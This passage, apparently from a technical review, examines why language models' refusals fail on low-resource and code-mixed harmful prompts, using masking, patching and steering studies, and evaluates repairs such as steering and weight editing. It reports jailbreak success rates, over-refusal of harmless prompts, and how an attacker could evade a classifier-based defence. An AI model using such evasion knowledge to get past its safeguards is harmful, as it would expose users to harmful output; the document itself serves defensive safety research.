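To test the pathways, they set every neuron on them to its average activation on benign inputs. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the non-English languages.

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | All pathways masked | Only those shared with English masked |
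|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 82.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 77.4 | 79.0 |

Masking the same number of random pathways changed the rates by less than three points, so the shared pathways matter. They account for more of the damage than the shared attention neurons did in *Who Transfers Safety?*. That agrees with the large effect of masking the safety kernel, which also lies in the MLPs.

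Oddly, in the Qwen results, masking only the shared pathways did more damage than masking the full set, which includes them. Masking the full set may have garbled some replies, which the judge would not have counted as harmful. It may also have disabled neurons that promote compliance.

Miao and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts in other languages fail to reach the pathways that support refusal. Their masking test cannot establish this, because it disables the neurons themselves and would have the same effect even if the connections between them did not matter. Most of the connections are also inferred only from neurons being active together. In Gemma-2-9B, 108 of the 3,971 pathways met the second condition, which involves changing a neuron and observing the result. In Qwen3-8B, 1,812 of 5,038 did.

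Kompella and Mahajan's interventions have a similar limit, since they strengthen or weaken whole components without testing the connections between them. Weng and colleagues come closer to testing these connections by changing an early component and then preventing later ones from responding. A multilingual version could copy attention outputs from the English form of a harmful request into its Hindi form, then hold the late experts at their original outputs. If the copied outputs restored refusal only when the late experts could respond, the fault would lie in what those experts receive. If they did not restore refusal at all, the fault would more likely lie in the late experts that handle Hindi.

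## What happens in the hidden layers when a prompt mixes languages

The probes, directions and circuits that researchers have compared across languages come almost entirely from monolingual prompts. Saliency drift is an exception, since Banerjee and colleagues computed it on mixed prompts, but it treats everything between the input words and the output as one function. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (2026), an attack paper, measures a refusal-direction score on mixed harmful prompts, but uses it to find failures rather than explain them. As of December 2026, no known study patches activations or traces a circuit on mixed harmful prompts.

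The most specific explanation of these failures is therefore inferred from model behaviour. Ifebi and colleagues propose that code-switching disrupts "language-identification routing", presumably how a model identifies the language it is reading and processes the text to match. They base this on failure rates in Minionese, where full translation causes far more failures in languages with little training text, as one would expect if the model represents harm poorly in those languages. Failure rates under code-switching vary less with the amount of training text, so they infer that code-switching works independently of how well the model represents the content.

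The more even rates could have a simpler cause. In a code-switched Minionese prompt, the translated phrase is the only part the model can fail to understand, whatever the language. This would narrow the gap between languages even if mixing did not affect how the model identifies them. The rates also vary a lot between languages in the same tier.

The paper reports no internal test of the explanation. Its probes and angles come from full translations, and the plots of its several refusal directions do not show which prompts were used. Ifebi and colleagues describe the link between behaviour and mechanism as correlational. They leave activation patching to future work and say it would directly check the routing explanation.

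The component-translation experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some evidence that mixing two languages is not enough on its own to disrupt routing. Mistral Small 4 refused less often when the harmful content was in Spanish than when the part asking for it was. If mixing alone were enough, it should matter little which part is in Spanish. The model may have missed the harmful words when they were in Spanish. However, the two parts differed in length, and the other three models showed smaller differences.

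### A signal that survives mixing

Mixing languages could change a model's activations so much that no direction computed from ordinary text would still work. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested this with harmless questions and a different signal, whether the model's answer is correct. The questions were in Hindi, English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of the two. A program made the Hinglish versions from 2,242 Hindi questions and their source passages by replacing some of the content words with English ones, with a target of 40%, and leaving the Hindi grammar in place.

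Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and probes predicted from their activations which answers were correct. Probes trained only on Hindi or only on English had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99 on Hinglish. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they scored within 0.05 of a probe trained on Hinglish or beat it. The Hindi-trained probes always transferred better than the English-trained ones, which is unsurprising because the mixed text kept the Hindi grammar and many of the Hindi words.

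Two features of the data weaken this result. The models rarely gave answers that counted as correct in Hinglish (24% for Llama, 6% for Qwen and under 1% for Mistral). The English-trained probes also did better on Hinglish (0.88 to 0.94) than on English (0.76 to 0.89), which suggests that correct and incorrect Hinglish answers differed in some obvious way, possibly in the language of the answer. Singh scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong language would count as incorrect, and a probe could succeed by detecting the language.

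The study is therefore reasonable evidence that synthetic Hinglish does not completely scramble the activations, but it does not show that a harm signal survives in the same way. Testing that would require repeating the study with harmful and harmless requests, preferably in matched pairs.

### Moving mixed prompts towards English

*Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation* (Yadav, 2026) comes closest to an internal intervention on harmful mixed prompts, although it mainly studies the quality of advice. It compared nine models on English and Hinglish versions of 600 prompts in ten fields, including medicine and technical support. Its main measure, instructional density, counts the commands in a reply and adds half a point for each structured block, such as a list. On average, instructional density was 11.3% lower in Hinglish than in English. Yadav calls this a collapse, but the loss is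 modest. Bilingual raters' scores agreed well with the automatic ones.

Yadav then compared activations for 50 pairs of prompts. The English and Hinglish versions had cosine similarities above 0.95 up to about layer 10 and diverged from around layer 12. The differences between them were most concentrated at layer 13, where a single direction accounted for 26% of their variation according to the main text, or 45% according to the appendix. The steering vector is the average difference at the final token:

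$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{English}}-\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{mixed}}\big),\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Yadav added the vector $\mathbf{v}$ halfway through the model, at the prompt tokens only. The main tests used $\alpha=1$, which makes the added vector as long as the activation $\mathbf{h}$ it modifies. For example, if $\mathbf{h}=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $\mathbf{v}$ points along the first coordinate, the added vector is $(5,0)$ and the result is $(8,4)$.

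Steering improved the advice of five of the six models tested by 1.6 to 5.8 points and slightly worsened Qwen2.5-7B's. On Phi-3.5 Mini, the model that gained most, steering with a random vector lowered the score by 2.5 points. Having the model reason in English and then translate its answer raised the score by only 0.1 points.

The safety test used 300 harmful and 300 harmless mixed-language prompts, and three trained annotators judged the replies without knowing which came from a steered model. Steering reduced harmful guidance from 43.3% to 20.3% and refusals of harmless requests from 12.5% to 5.0%. It also reduced both kinds of error on MultiJail, where the share of harmful replies fell from 18.4% to 9.2%.

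The fall in both errors suggests that the model got better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, since a vector that only made it more inclined to refuse would have increased refusals of harmless requests. But the paper does not say which model it tested for safety, and it reports no random vector for that test, a control that a disturbance of this size needs.

Even a well-controlled result would not identify the cause of the failure, because the vector, like translation into English, could help whether the model had misread the request, missed the harm or failed to act on it. The vector also reflects more than the effect of mixing, since vectors computed from technical-support prompts gave improvements 44 to 63% smaller in medicine, law and finance than vectors computed within those fields.

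### When the answer changes language

Models also switch languages in their answers when the prompt contains only one. Researchers understand the internal causes of this problem better than those of problems with mixed prompts, and their findings show where a model controls the language it writes in.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-8B, which often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. They used a refined version of the logit lens to see which words ranked highest at each layer just before the switch. English words ranked highest in the middle layers whether or not the answer went on to use the right language, but words in the right language overtook them in the last few layers only in successful answers.

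The first wrong token has a large effect on what follows. When the researchers replaced only that token with one from a version of the model trained on more languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from 40% to 73%.

To find the neurons responsible, they then measured how much each MLP neuron raised the log probability of the token at the switch, and compared this with the same measurement in the multilingual version. Switching off the 100 neurons whose importance differed most between the two raised the average share of correct lines across 14 languages from 35.7% to 77.8%, and performance on two general tasks fell only slightly. Switching off the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect, so how often a neuron was associated with the error was a poor guide to whether it caused the error.

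Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SASFT*, studied a rarer error, in which a model inserts Chinese into an answer in another language. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to one language and measured each feature's value before the ReLU. In all five models, the Chinese feature was higher just before the first Chinese token than at earlier tokens. Subtracting the feature's direction from the final layer just before that token reduced the switching, and subtracting more of it reduced the switching further. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, which is good evidence that the Chinese feature contributes to the switch.

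Deng and colleagues also trained models to keep such features low while writing in other languages. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this cut unwanted switching by more than half in most cases. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, the share of answers that switched to Korean fell from 0.81% to 0.13%.

Both studies place control of the output language in or near the final layers. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) also finds that information about language identity is concentrated in these layers in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. The harmfulness directions that control refusal take effect earlier, around the middle layers, so a fault in choosing the output language is unlikely to explain why a model misses the harm in a mixed-language prompt.

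It could still explain why a model detects the harm but does not refuse. Kompella and Mahajan found that Sarvam-30B uses almost entirely different experts in its late layers for harmful prompts in English and in Indian languages. Such a model might not route a mixed prompt clearly to either set of experts, which would be a late-layer version of the routing explanation. None of the three studies of answer language tests this, because their prompts were neither mixed nor chosen to be harmful.

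### The English-region hypothesis

Cohere Labs volunteers found that Tiny Aya sometimes gave confused replies to harmful mixed-language prompts, switching languages in the answer. They also fine-tuned the model on harmful examples to test its safeguards on mixed prompts. As few as 50 examples weakened safety, though how much depended heavily on one training setting. Fine-tuning on English data raised the share of confused replies from about 30% to 44 to 45%.

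The team hypothesizes that safety depends on a small part of the activation space, tuned during training to English and to text the model processes much like English. A mixed prompt could lie between the regions for several languages, outside the area where the safety signal is reliable. The model would then not interpret the request clearly enough to make any decision about it.

This remains a hypothesis. The internal evidence for it comes from the attention patterns on a single prompt. The model handled the mix of English and Hindi in Latin letters fairly smoothly, but adding a Chinese character disrupted the patterns. The team says the result needs replication on more prompts and models before anyone gives it weight. An unfamiliar or out-of-place character might also disrupt attention in a prompt unrelated to safety.

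Singh's probes and the high early-layer similarities in Yadav's study count against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a model treats mixed text as wholly foreign. A narrower version could still be true, since harm detection might be more fragile than the signals those studies measured. Researchers could test this by scoring harmful and harmless mixed prompts along a harmfulness direction computed from English. If the narrower version is right, the two groups' scores should overlap more than they do for prompts in either language alone.

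### A patching test on respelled requests

The nearest published patching test changes how a request is spelled instead of mixing languages. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters the same harmful requests in ordinary and respelled forms, with Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters and English written with digits in place of some letters. The average refusal rate fell from 93% in Arabic script to 25% in Latin letters, but 64% of the replies to the romanised requests were off topic. No combination of model and respelling produced specific harmful content in more than 4.5% of replies.

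The models often understood requests that they failed to refuse. Qwen3-4B chose the correct meaning of romanised Arabic requests from four similar options 78.5% of the time, but refused only 5% of such requests. Bin Safi read the choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse to choose. When models first rewrote a request in its usual spelling and then answered the rewritten version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling.

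To test patching, Bin Safi saved the activation at the final token of the ordinary prompt and inserted it into the run on the respelled prompt, one layer at a time. As a control, Bin Safi inserted the activation from an unrelated harmful request instead. At the layer where patching worked best, the matched activation restored refusal at a rate less than 10 percentage points above the unrelated one in 27 of 30 combinations. The final token's activation evidently carries a general push towards refusal, so inserting it produces a refusal whatever went wrong earlier. Patching only at the final token therefore cannot locate the fault.

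### An experiment that could locate the fault

A better test for mixed prompts would start with three versions of each harmful request: English, fully translated and mixed. Suppose that a refusal score, such as the log odds of a typical refusal opener, is 4 for the English version and −2 for the mixed one. The researcher copies an activation from the English run into the mixed run, and the score rises to 2.5. Recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

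$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{mixed}}}{s_{\text{English}}-s_{\text{mixed}}}=\frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=0.75$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the English score. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how different kinds of training affect refusal, scales its patching results in a similar way. The measure is unreliable when the two original scores are close. If they were 4 and 3.8, a random change of 0.1 would count as a recovery of 0.5, so the test should use only requests with a large gap.

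The translated version helps separate the effect of mixing from that of the second language. If the translated version scores 3 and the mixed version scores −2, the model can handle the second language when it isn't mixed, so the mixing is the likely problem. If both score −2, poor handling of the second language could explain the failure.

The mixed prompts also need to contain similar amounts of translated text. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini's rate of unsafe answers was 13.2 points higher when the harmful part of a request was translated into Chinese than when the asking part was, but only among requests where translating the harmful part changed more pieces of text. The gap was zero among requests where both translations changed the same number of pieces. The two groups contained different requests, so this does not prove that the amount of translation was responsible. The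 refusal score must also cover refusal openers in both languages, or it will count a refusal in Hindi as compliance.

Choosing where to patch is harder. The template tokens after the request are identical in all three versions, so their positions line up. But patching the final token at the last layer copies the English output, so recovery is always 1. A useful test also has to patch the request, where the words may not line up. A phrase of four English tokens might become eleven in Yoruba, in a different order, so copying activations token by token would put one word's activation in another word's place.

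One solution is to copy only the activation at the end of the phrase, where attention can combine information from all its words. Another is to copy the activations at English words that both prompts share and that come after the translated phrase. Shared words before the phrase are not useful, because attention only passes information from earlier words to later ones. If patching the phrase restores refusal but patching the shared words does not, the problem is probably in how the model processes the phrase itself. If patching the shared words works better, the problem may be in how the model connects the phrase with its context.

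Copying in the opposite direction would test whether the mixed prompt's activation for the phrase carries enough information for the model to refuse. The researcher would insert that activation into the English run at, say, layer 12, and block later tokens from attending to the original English phrase from that layer on. If the model still refuses, the activation probably carried enough information, and the fault lies elsewhere. But some information about the harm may have reached other positions before layer 12, so the researcher would need to repeat the test at several layers.

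The results would mean little without comparing different sources for the copied activation:

| Source of the activation copied into the mixed run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| English version of the same request | how much of the lost refusal the patch restores |
| Full translation of the same request | whether the same language without mixing also restores it |
| Unrelated harmful request in English | whether any harmful request would work as well |
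| Harmless counterpart in English | whether English activations alone cause refusals |
| Random vector of the same size | whether any disturbance would do it |
| The mixed prompt itself | whether the procedure works, since nothing should change |

If activations from the matched English request give a recovery of 0.75 and those from an unrelated harmful request give 0.70, the patch has mostly transferred a general tendency to refuse. A recovery of 0.20 from the unrelated request would be much better evidence that the patch supplied something missing from the model's representation of the mixed prompt. The researcher should also patch harmless mixed prompts with activations from their English versions. If the model then refuses those prompts, the patch has not repaired its recognition of harm.

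## Correcting failures by steering activations while the model runs

Adding a harmfulness direction to a model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse almost any prompt, so steering can restore refusals before anyone knows why they failed. Its main weakness as a repair is that the model also becomes more likely to refuse harmless prompts, which are most of what a deployed model receives.

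### When every prompt gets the same push

Consider again a model that refuses any prompt with a harmfulness score above 4, and suppose every score is 4 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Adding 4 to every score fully corrects the Yoruba scores, but it also raises harmless English prompts that scored 0, 1 and 2 to 4, 5 and 6, so the model refuses two of the three. Within one language, adding the same number to every score keeps the prompts in the same order, so it works like lowering the refusal threshold. Where the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, catching more of the harmful ones means refusing more of the harmless ones.

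Wang and colleagues cut compliance to nearly zero in most languages by steering every prompt, but did not measure this cost. Faruna did, using a rule that sets a minimum score $\alpha$ along the English direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\max\big(0,\ \alpha-\hat{\mathbf{v}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

The rule leaves prompts above the minimum alone and raises all others to exactly $\alpha$. Harmful and harmless prompts that started below the minimum therefore end up with the same score, and the model can distinguish them only by other features. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B in Hausa, where the model refused 4% of harmful prompts without steering.

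| Minimum score | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| 50 | 45 | 34 | 11 |
| 70 | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Raising the minimum from 30 to 70 doubled refusals of harmful prompts and quadrupled refusals of harmless ones. The test used only 50 harmless prompts, so the differences in selectivity are uncertain, but the rise in refusals of these prompts is clear.

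Steering every prompt does not always cause this many refusals of harmless prompts. In Igala, a minimum of 70 made the same model refuse 51% of harmful prompts and only 6% of harmless ones. Sarvam-30B also refused only 4% of benign prompts when Kompella and Mahajan added their direction. However, the right setting varies between models and languages, and Faruna found no usable setting for Llama-3-8B. At the settings that restored the most refusals, that model refused 96 to 100% of harmless prompts in all six languages tested.

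Some of the restored refusals were also not genuine. Faruna had one annotator read 128 replies. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of the replies counted as refusals said that the model was unsure of the language. In Llama-3.1-70B, 92% of the counted refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine, but Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless prompts.

To keep Llama-3-8B from refusing harmless prompts, Faruna replaced the averaged direction with the direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature. This raised refusal of harmful prompts by 70 points in Igbo but only 6 in Yoruba. Faruna did not measure refusal of harmless prompts here either, and inferred that it was low because steering changed the model's output probabilities only slightly. That inference depends on the change staying below a limit, and the change in Igbo was more than twice that limit.

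### Making the push depend on the prompt

Conditional steering intervenes only if the prompt meets a condition. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses one vector to detect unsafe prompts and another to produce refusals. According to *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the side effects of such interventions, CAST measures how closely the model's activation lines up with the detection vector by comparing the activation with its projection onto that vector. If the result meets the condition, CAST adds the refusal vector throughout the reply.

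The check happens once, while the model processes the prompt. The original paper warns that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings and that a flawed refusal vector may not produce a refusal even when the check correctly identifies an unsafe prompt.

*AdaSteer* (2025) varies the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. It measures where a prompt lies along a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction, then calculates how strongly to steer along each. On Llama-3.1, it steered jailbreak prompts strongly towards refusal and applied more of the harmfulness vector, which counteracts refusal, to harmless prompts. Replacing the harmfulness vector with the reverse of the rejection vector left the defence about as effective but made the model less useful.

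CAST and AdaSteer both rely on the position of a prompt's activations. If the same request's activations are in a different position in Amharic than in English, CAST may miss the request and AdaSteer may steer with the wrong strength.

### A classifier calibrated for each language

Aziz and colleagues designed their repair for this shift. They had found that a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages still separates many low-resource prompts, but that harmful prompts score lower on it. Their method has five steps:

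1. For each of ten high-resource languages, compute a harmfulness direction at the middle layer where removing the pooled direction most reduced refusal.
2. Find ten perpendicular vectors that span these directions, and describe each prompt by its ten coordinates along them.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to label prompts as harmful or harmless from these coordinates. The training data are 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each high-resource language, plus 32 of each in the target language.
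4. Choose the score above which the classifier labels a prompt harmful.
5. If it labels the prompt harmful, add the pooled harmfulness direction while the model replies. If it labels the prompt harmless, remove that direction.

Ten directions span at most ten dimensions, so step 2 preserves all the information in the separate languages' directions. Using ten dimensions instead of one modestly raised the classifier's average F1 score, from 0.776 to 0.810. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

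The paper's text describes step 4 as setting the threshold on the 64 target-language examples alone, but its algorithm uses all 4,064 training examples, including those 64. The first description is more plausible because the 64 examples had a large effect on Llama.

The strength of the addition comes from scores in the high-resource languages:

$$\lambda=Q_{0.75}(\text{harmful scores})-Q_{0.25}(\text{harmless scores})$$

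$Q_{0.75}$ is the value that a quarter of harmful prompts exceed, and $Q_{0.25}$ is the value that a quarter of harmless prompts fall below. If these are 7 and 1, $\lambda$ is 6, and a harmful Khmer prompt that scores 2 rises to 8. The rule avoids tuning the strength for each language, but the push is large enough to move a prompt from the lower quartile of the harmless scores to the upper quartile of the harmful ones. The model will therefore probably refuse a harmless prompt that the classifier wrongly flags.

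Aziz and colleagues call the method training-free because it changes none of the language model's billions of weights, although step 3 does train a classifier. The classifier learns ten coefficients and a constant, and uses activations the model has already computed to select one of two operations to apply to them. Switching the classifier off restores the original model exactly. The protection is part of the software running the model, so anyone who downloads only the weights gets the model without it.

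### Results in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the method in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows selectivity averaged over these languages. CAST and AdaSteer used the same high-resource data and the same 64 target-language examples as the full method.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
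| Aziz and colleagues, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Aziz and colleagues, with target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The full method raised average selectivity by about 20 points. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. CAST barely changed selectivity, and AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of harmless prompts.

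AdaSteer's poor result may be due more to the adaptation than to the method. With the training data its developers released, its average selectivity was 29.4 points, far better than with the matched data. CAST averaged 30.9 points with its own data. The new method still leads both versions of AdaSteer and CAST by more than 20 points, but its lead of nearly 48 points over the adapted AdaSteer exaggerates its advantage.

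On Llama, steering with high-resource data alone was worse than no steering. Harmful refusal fell in all six languages, for example from 44.8% to 25.3% in Khmer. The likely reason is that when the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, step 5 removes the direction that might have led the model to refuse, whereas CAST would leave the prompt unsteered. Adding the target-language examples corrected enough of these mistakes to raise selectivity above the unsteered level in every language.

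Refusal rates also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. With the full method, Gemma refused 96.7% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 3.6% of harmless ones. Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

Two features of the test probably make the cost to harmless users look smaller than it is:

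- The harmless prompts were everyday instructions. Schwarz's English test suggests that a classifier trained on such easy data could wrongly flag many harmless questions about medicine or computer security.
- The result depends on the judge. When Aziz and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, Qwen's measured harmless refusal rose by an average of 12 points across the four low-resource languages they compared, while its harmful refusal barely changed.

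The researchers also tried harmful prompts from IndoSafety, a benchmark that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. This test measures how many refusals the method loses by steering only the prompts it flags. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Classifier decides | Every prompt steered |
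|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2 | 60.4 | 62.4 |

The gains suggest that the method does not depend on quirks of Google Translate. Letting the classifier decide lowered the results by only 2 to 4 points, but this comparison covers only harmful prompts, so it does not show how many harmless Indonesian requests the classifier kept the model from refusing.

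### Effects on knowledge and speed

Steering raised average accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, by 0.4 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Gemma, and left it unchanged for Llama. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the models' usefulness.

The test could barely have detected a loss, because its questions have four options and guessing gives about 25%. Before steering, Qwen scored between 26.2 and 28.0% and Gemma between 23.0 and 28.9%. Only Llama had much room to get worse, with 34.5% in Swahili and 33.4% in Sinhala. The test also doesn't include Burmese or Khmer. A better test in these languages would check whether steered models still answer harmless requests accurately and fluently.

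The evidence on speed is stronger. For replies of 128 tokens, the method increased generation time by 0.7% on Gemma, 1.8% on Qwen and 2.2% on Llama. The adapted CAST increased it by 3.4 to 13.6%, and AdaSteer by 8.7 to 10.1%. The method adds little time because it classifies each prompt only once, using activations the model has already computed.

Faruna likewise reports little loss of knowledge. According to the abstract, scores on an English test fell by less than 0.35 points, yet the paper's results include a drop of 0.98 points on Mistral-7B. Even that drop is small, but an English test doesn't measure how steering affects a model's Yoruba.

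### Harm flagged but still not refused

The classifier and the addition can each fail. The table shows the outcomes, in percent, for all harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages under the full method.

| Model | Flagged and refused | Flagged, not refused | Missed but refused | Missed, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
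| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 26.2 | 6.3 | 25.9 |

Flagged prompts thus make up 67.8% of the remaining failures on Qwen, 50.3% on Llama and 6.3% on Gemma.

The causes of the remaining failures differ by language even within one model. On Qwen, the classifier had missed 89% of the prompts that still failed in Burmese but only 23% in Amharic. Failures on prompts about local sensitivities were also harder to correct. On the part of IndoSafety that covers topics such as regional separatism and Indonesian religious tensions, Llama failed to refuse 49.8% of harmful prompts after the addition, compared with 37.8% across the whole benchmark. Yet the classifier missed only 2.4% of the harmful prompts in that part.

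One possible explanation is that the steering was too weak. Low-resource languages needed larger additions to reach their highest refusal rates, but $\lambda$ comes from high-resource scores. Stronger steering may not help, however, because adding more of a vector can change its effect instead of just amplifying it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model to a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result does not show that harmfulness directions behave this way.

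The method may also act at the wrong layer. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect in high-resource languages, but the best layer for adding it in Amharic could be different. In Sarvam-30B, steering at the same strength restored 93% of refusals at layer 8 but 29% at layer 14. Adding the direction at several layers and strengths on the prompts that Qwen still answers would show whether steering can make the model refuse them.

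### Mixed prompts

Aziz and colleagues, Faruna, and Ivanova steered models only on prompts that each used a single language. Yadav came closest to testing steering on harmful code-mixed prompts. Steering activations from Hinglish towards English on every prompt reduced both harmful replies and needless refusals, but Yadav did not compare this with steering along a random vector.

Code-mixing is a particular problem for a classifier with a separate threshold for each language. For a prompt in Hindi and English, the system would have to pick one of the two thresholds or set a new one. How much this matters probably depends on the model. Aziz and colleagues calibrated classifiers with one low-resource language and tested them on the other five. On Gemma, the average F1 score was 0.912 for the calibration language and 0.908 for the others. On Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

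Researchers could start by calibrating the classifier on only 32 harmful and 32 harmless code-mixed prompts, then comparing it with one calibrated on each language separately. The matched pairs in Minionese would suit this because the harmless prompts are also mixed, which would stop the classifier from treating mixing itself as a sign of harm.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) tested a simpler repair on spoken prompts that switch languages. Without changing their activations, it instructed audio language models to check that they had understood a request before acting on it. Most models refused modestly more harmful requests, but several also became overly cautious with harmless ones. When the speech also contained invented words, some models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, refused harmful requests less often than they did without the instructions. The repair failed in much the same way as steering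 every prompt.

### Simple translation as a rival

None of the studies of refusal steering compares its method with translating the prompt into English first, a comparison Faruna says still needs to be made. Translation would be hard to beat. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested had an average selectivity of 92.4 points on English prompts without steering. If translation were perfect, a translate-first system would reach the same figure in every language, compared with 54.5 points for steering.

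Real translation loses meaning, but steering would do better on this benchmark only if that loss lowered the models' selectivity by more than about 38 points. The drop would probably be smaller, because the test prompts were machine-translated from English and keep most of their meaning when translated back. Prompts that native speakers wrote in Amharic or Khmer would be a fairer test, and so would informal code-mixed text, which is harder to translate.

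Steering adds almost no delay, needs no second system and lets the model read the user's own words. A steering method could still translate the prompt into English, but only to decide whether to add the direction.

### Prompts designed to defeat the repair

The AdaSteer paper tested jailbreaks, but the studies of low-resource languages mostly used direct requests. Aziz and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee resistance to adversarial prompts, and Faruna excludes such prompts. Aziz and colleagues did test their classifier on MultiJail, but they used only the benchmark's plain harmful requests, without the jailbreak instruction that can accompany them. Gemma's best version averaged 93.3% accuracy over harmful and harmless prompts in that test.

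To evade a conditional method, an attacker must make a harmful prompt look harmless to its classifier. The classifier here is linear and reads a single layer at the final token, and Doda found that in English jailbreaks the evidence of harm often appears only at earlier tokens. Evasion would also have a worse result than under CAST, because this method removes the harmfulness direction from any prompt it labels harmless, so the model might answer a prompt it would have refused without steering. Using the classifier only to add the direction would avoid this risk, but the models would keep the unnecessary refusals that removal now prevents. On Gemma in Yoruba, for example, steering with high-resource data alone cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 30.4% to 19.6%.

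## Correcting failures by editing or training a few weights

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged. Other methods change them, so the repair stays in place when someone downloads the model. Researchers describe several such methods as targeted repairs, but they work differently:

- Sparse weight editing calculates a change to the weights from recorded activations, with no gradient training.
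- Soteria shifts the weights of selected attention heads by an amount taken from a second copy of the model.
- Neuron expansion and Safety Kernel fine-tuning train the model on refusals but let only selected neurons change.

Only sparse weight editing avoids training altogether. Soteria does not retrain the model that users get, but it requires fine-tuning a second copy first. Neuron expansion and Safety Kernel fine-tuning use ordinary training but keep most of the model's weights fixed.

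### Calculating an edit from English activations

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (ICML, 2026), Liang, Wang and Wang start from "safety neurons", MLP neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, which the researchers think explains the uneven results. They therefore change the neurons' input weights so that a harmful prompt in another language produces nearly the same activations as its English version.

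Let $X$ contain a layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the other languages, $Z$ its inputs for harmless prompts, $W_S$ the safety neurons' weights, and $Y$ the activations that the English versions of the harmful prompts produce. The gap to close is $D=Y-XW_S$. The edit $\Delta W$ is the matrix that minimises

$$\lVert X\Delta W-D\rVert^2+\gamma\lVert Z\Delta W\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

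The first term closes the gap. The second penalises any change in how the neurons respond to harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. Liang and colleagues also limit the rank of $\Delta W$, which is the number of independent directions it can act along. Without that limit, the solution is

$$\Delta W=\big(\lambda I+X^{\top}X+\gamma Z^{\top}Z\big)^{-1}X^{\top}D$$

A standard matrix factorisation then finds the best version of the edit at the permitted rank, so the whole edit can be computed in one pass.

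Suppose a neuron takes two features as input. Harmful Bengali prompts have the values $(1,1)$ and harmless ones $(1,0)$, and the neuron's activation on the harmful prompts is 3 below the English level. Adding 3 to the second weight closes the gap and leaves the activation on harmless prompts unchanged. But if both kinds of prompt have the values $(1,1)$, every edit to the weights affects them equally. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the best compromise raises the activation by 1.5 for both. The edit can therefore be selective only if the layer's inputs already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in that language.

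### Safety and ability after the edit

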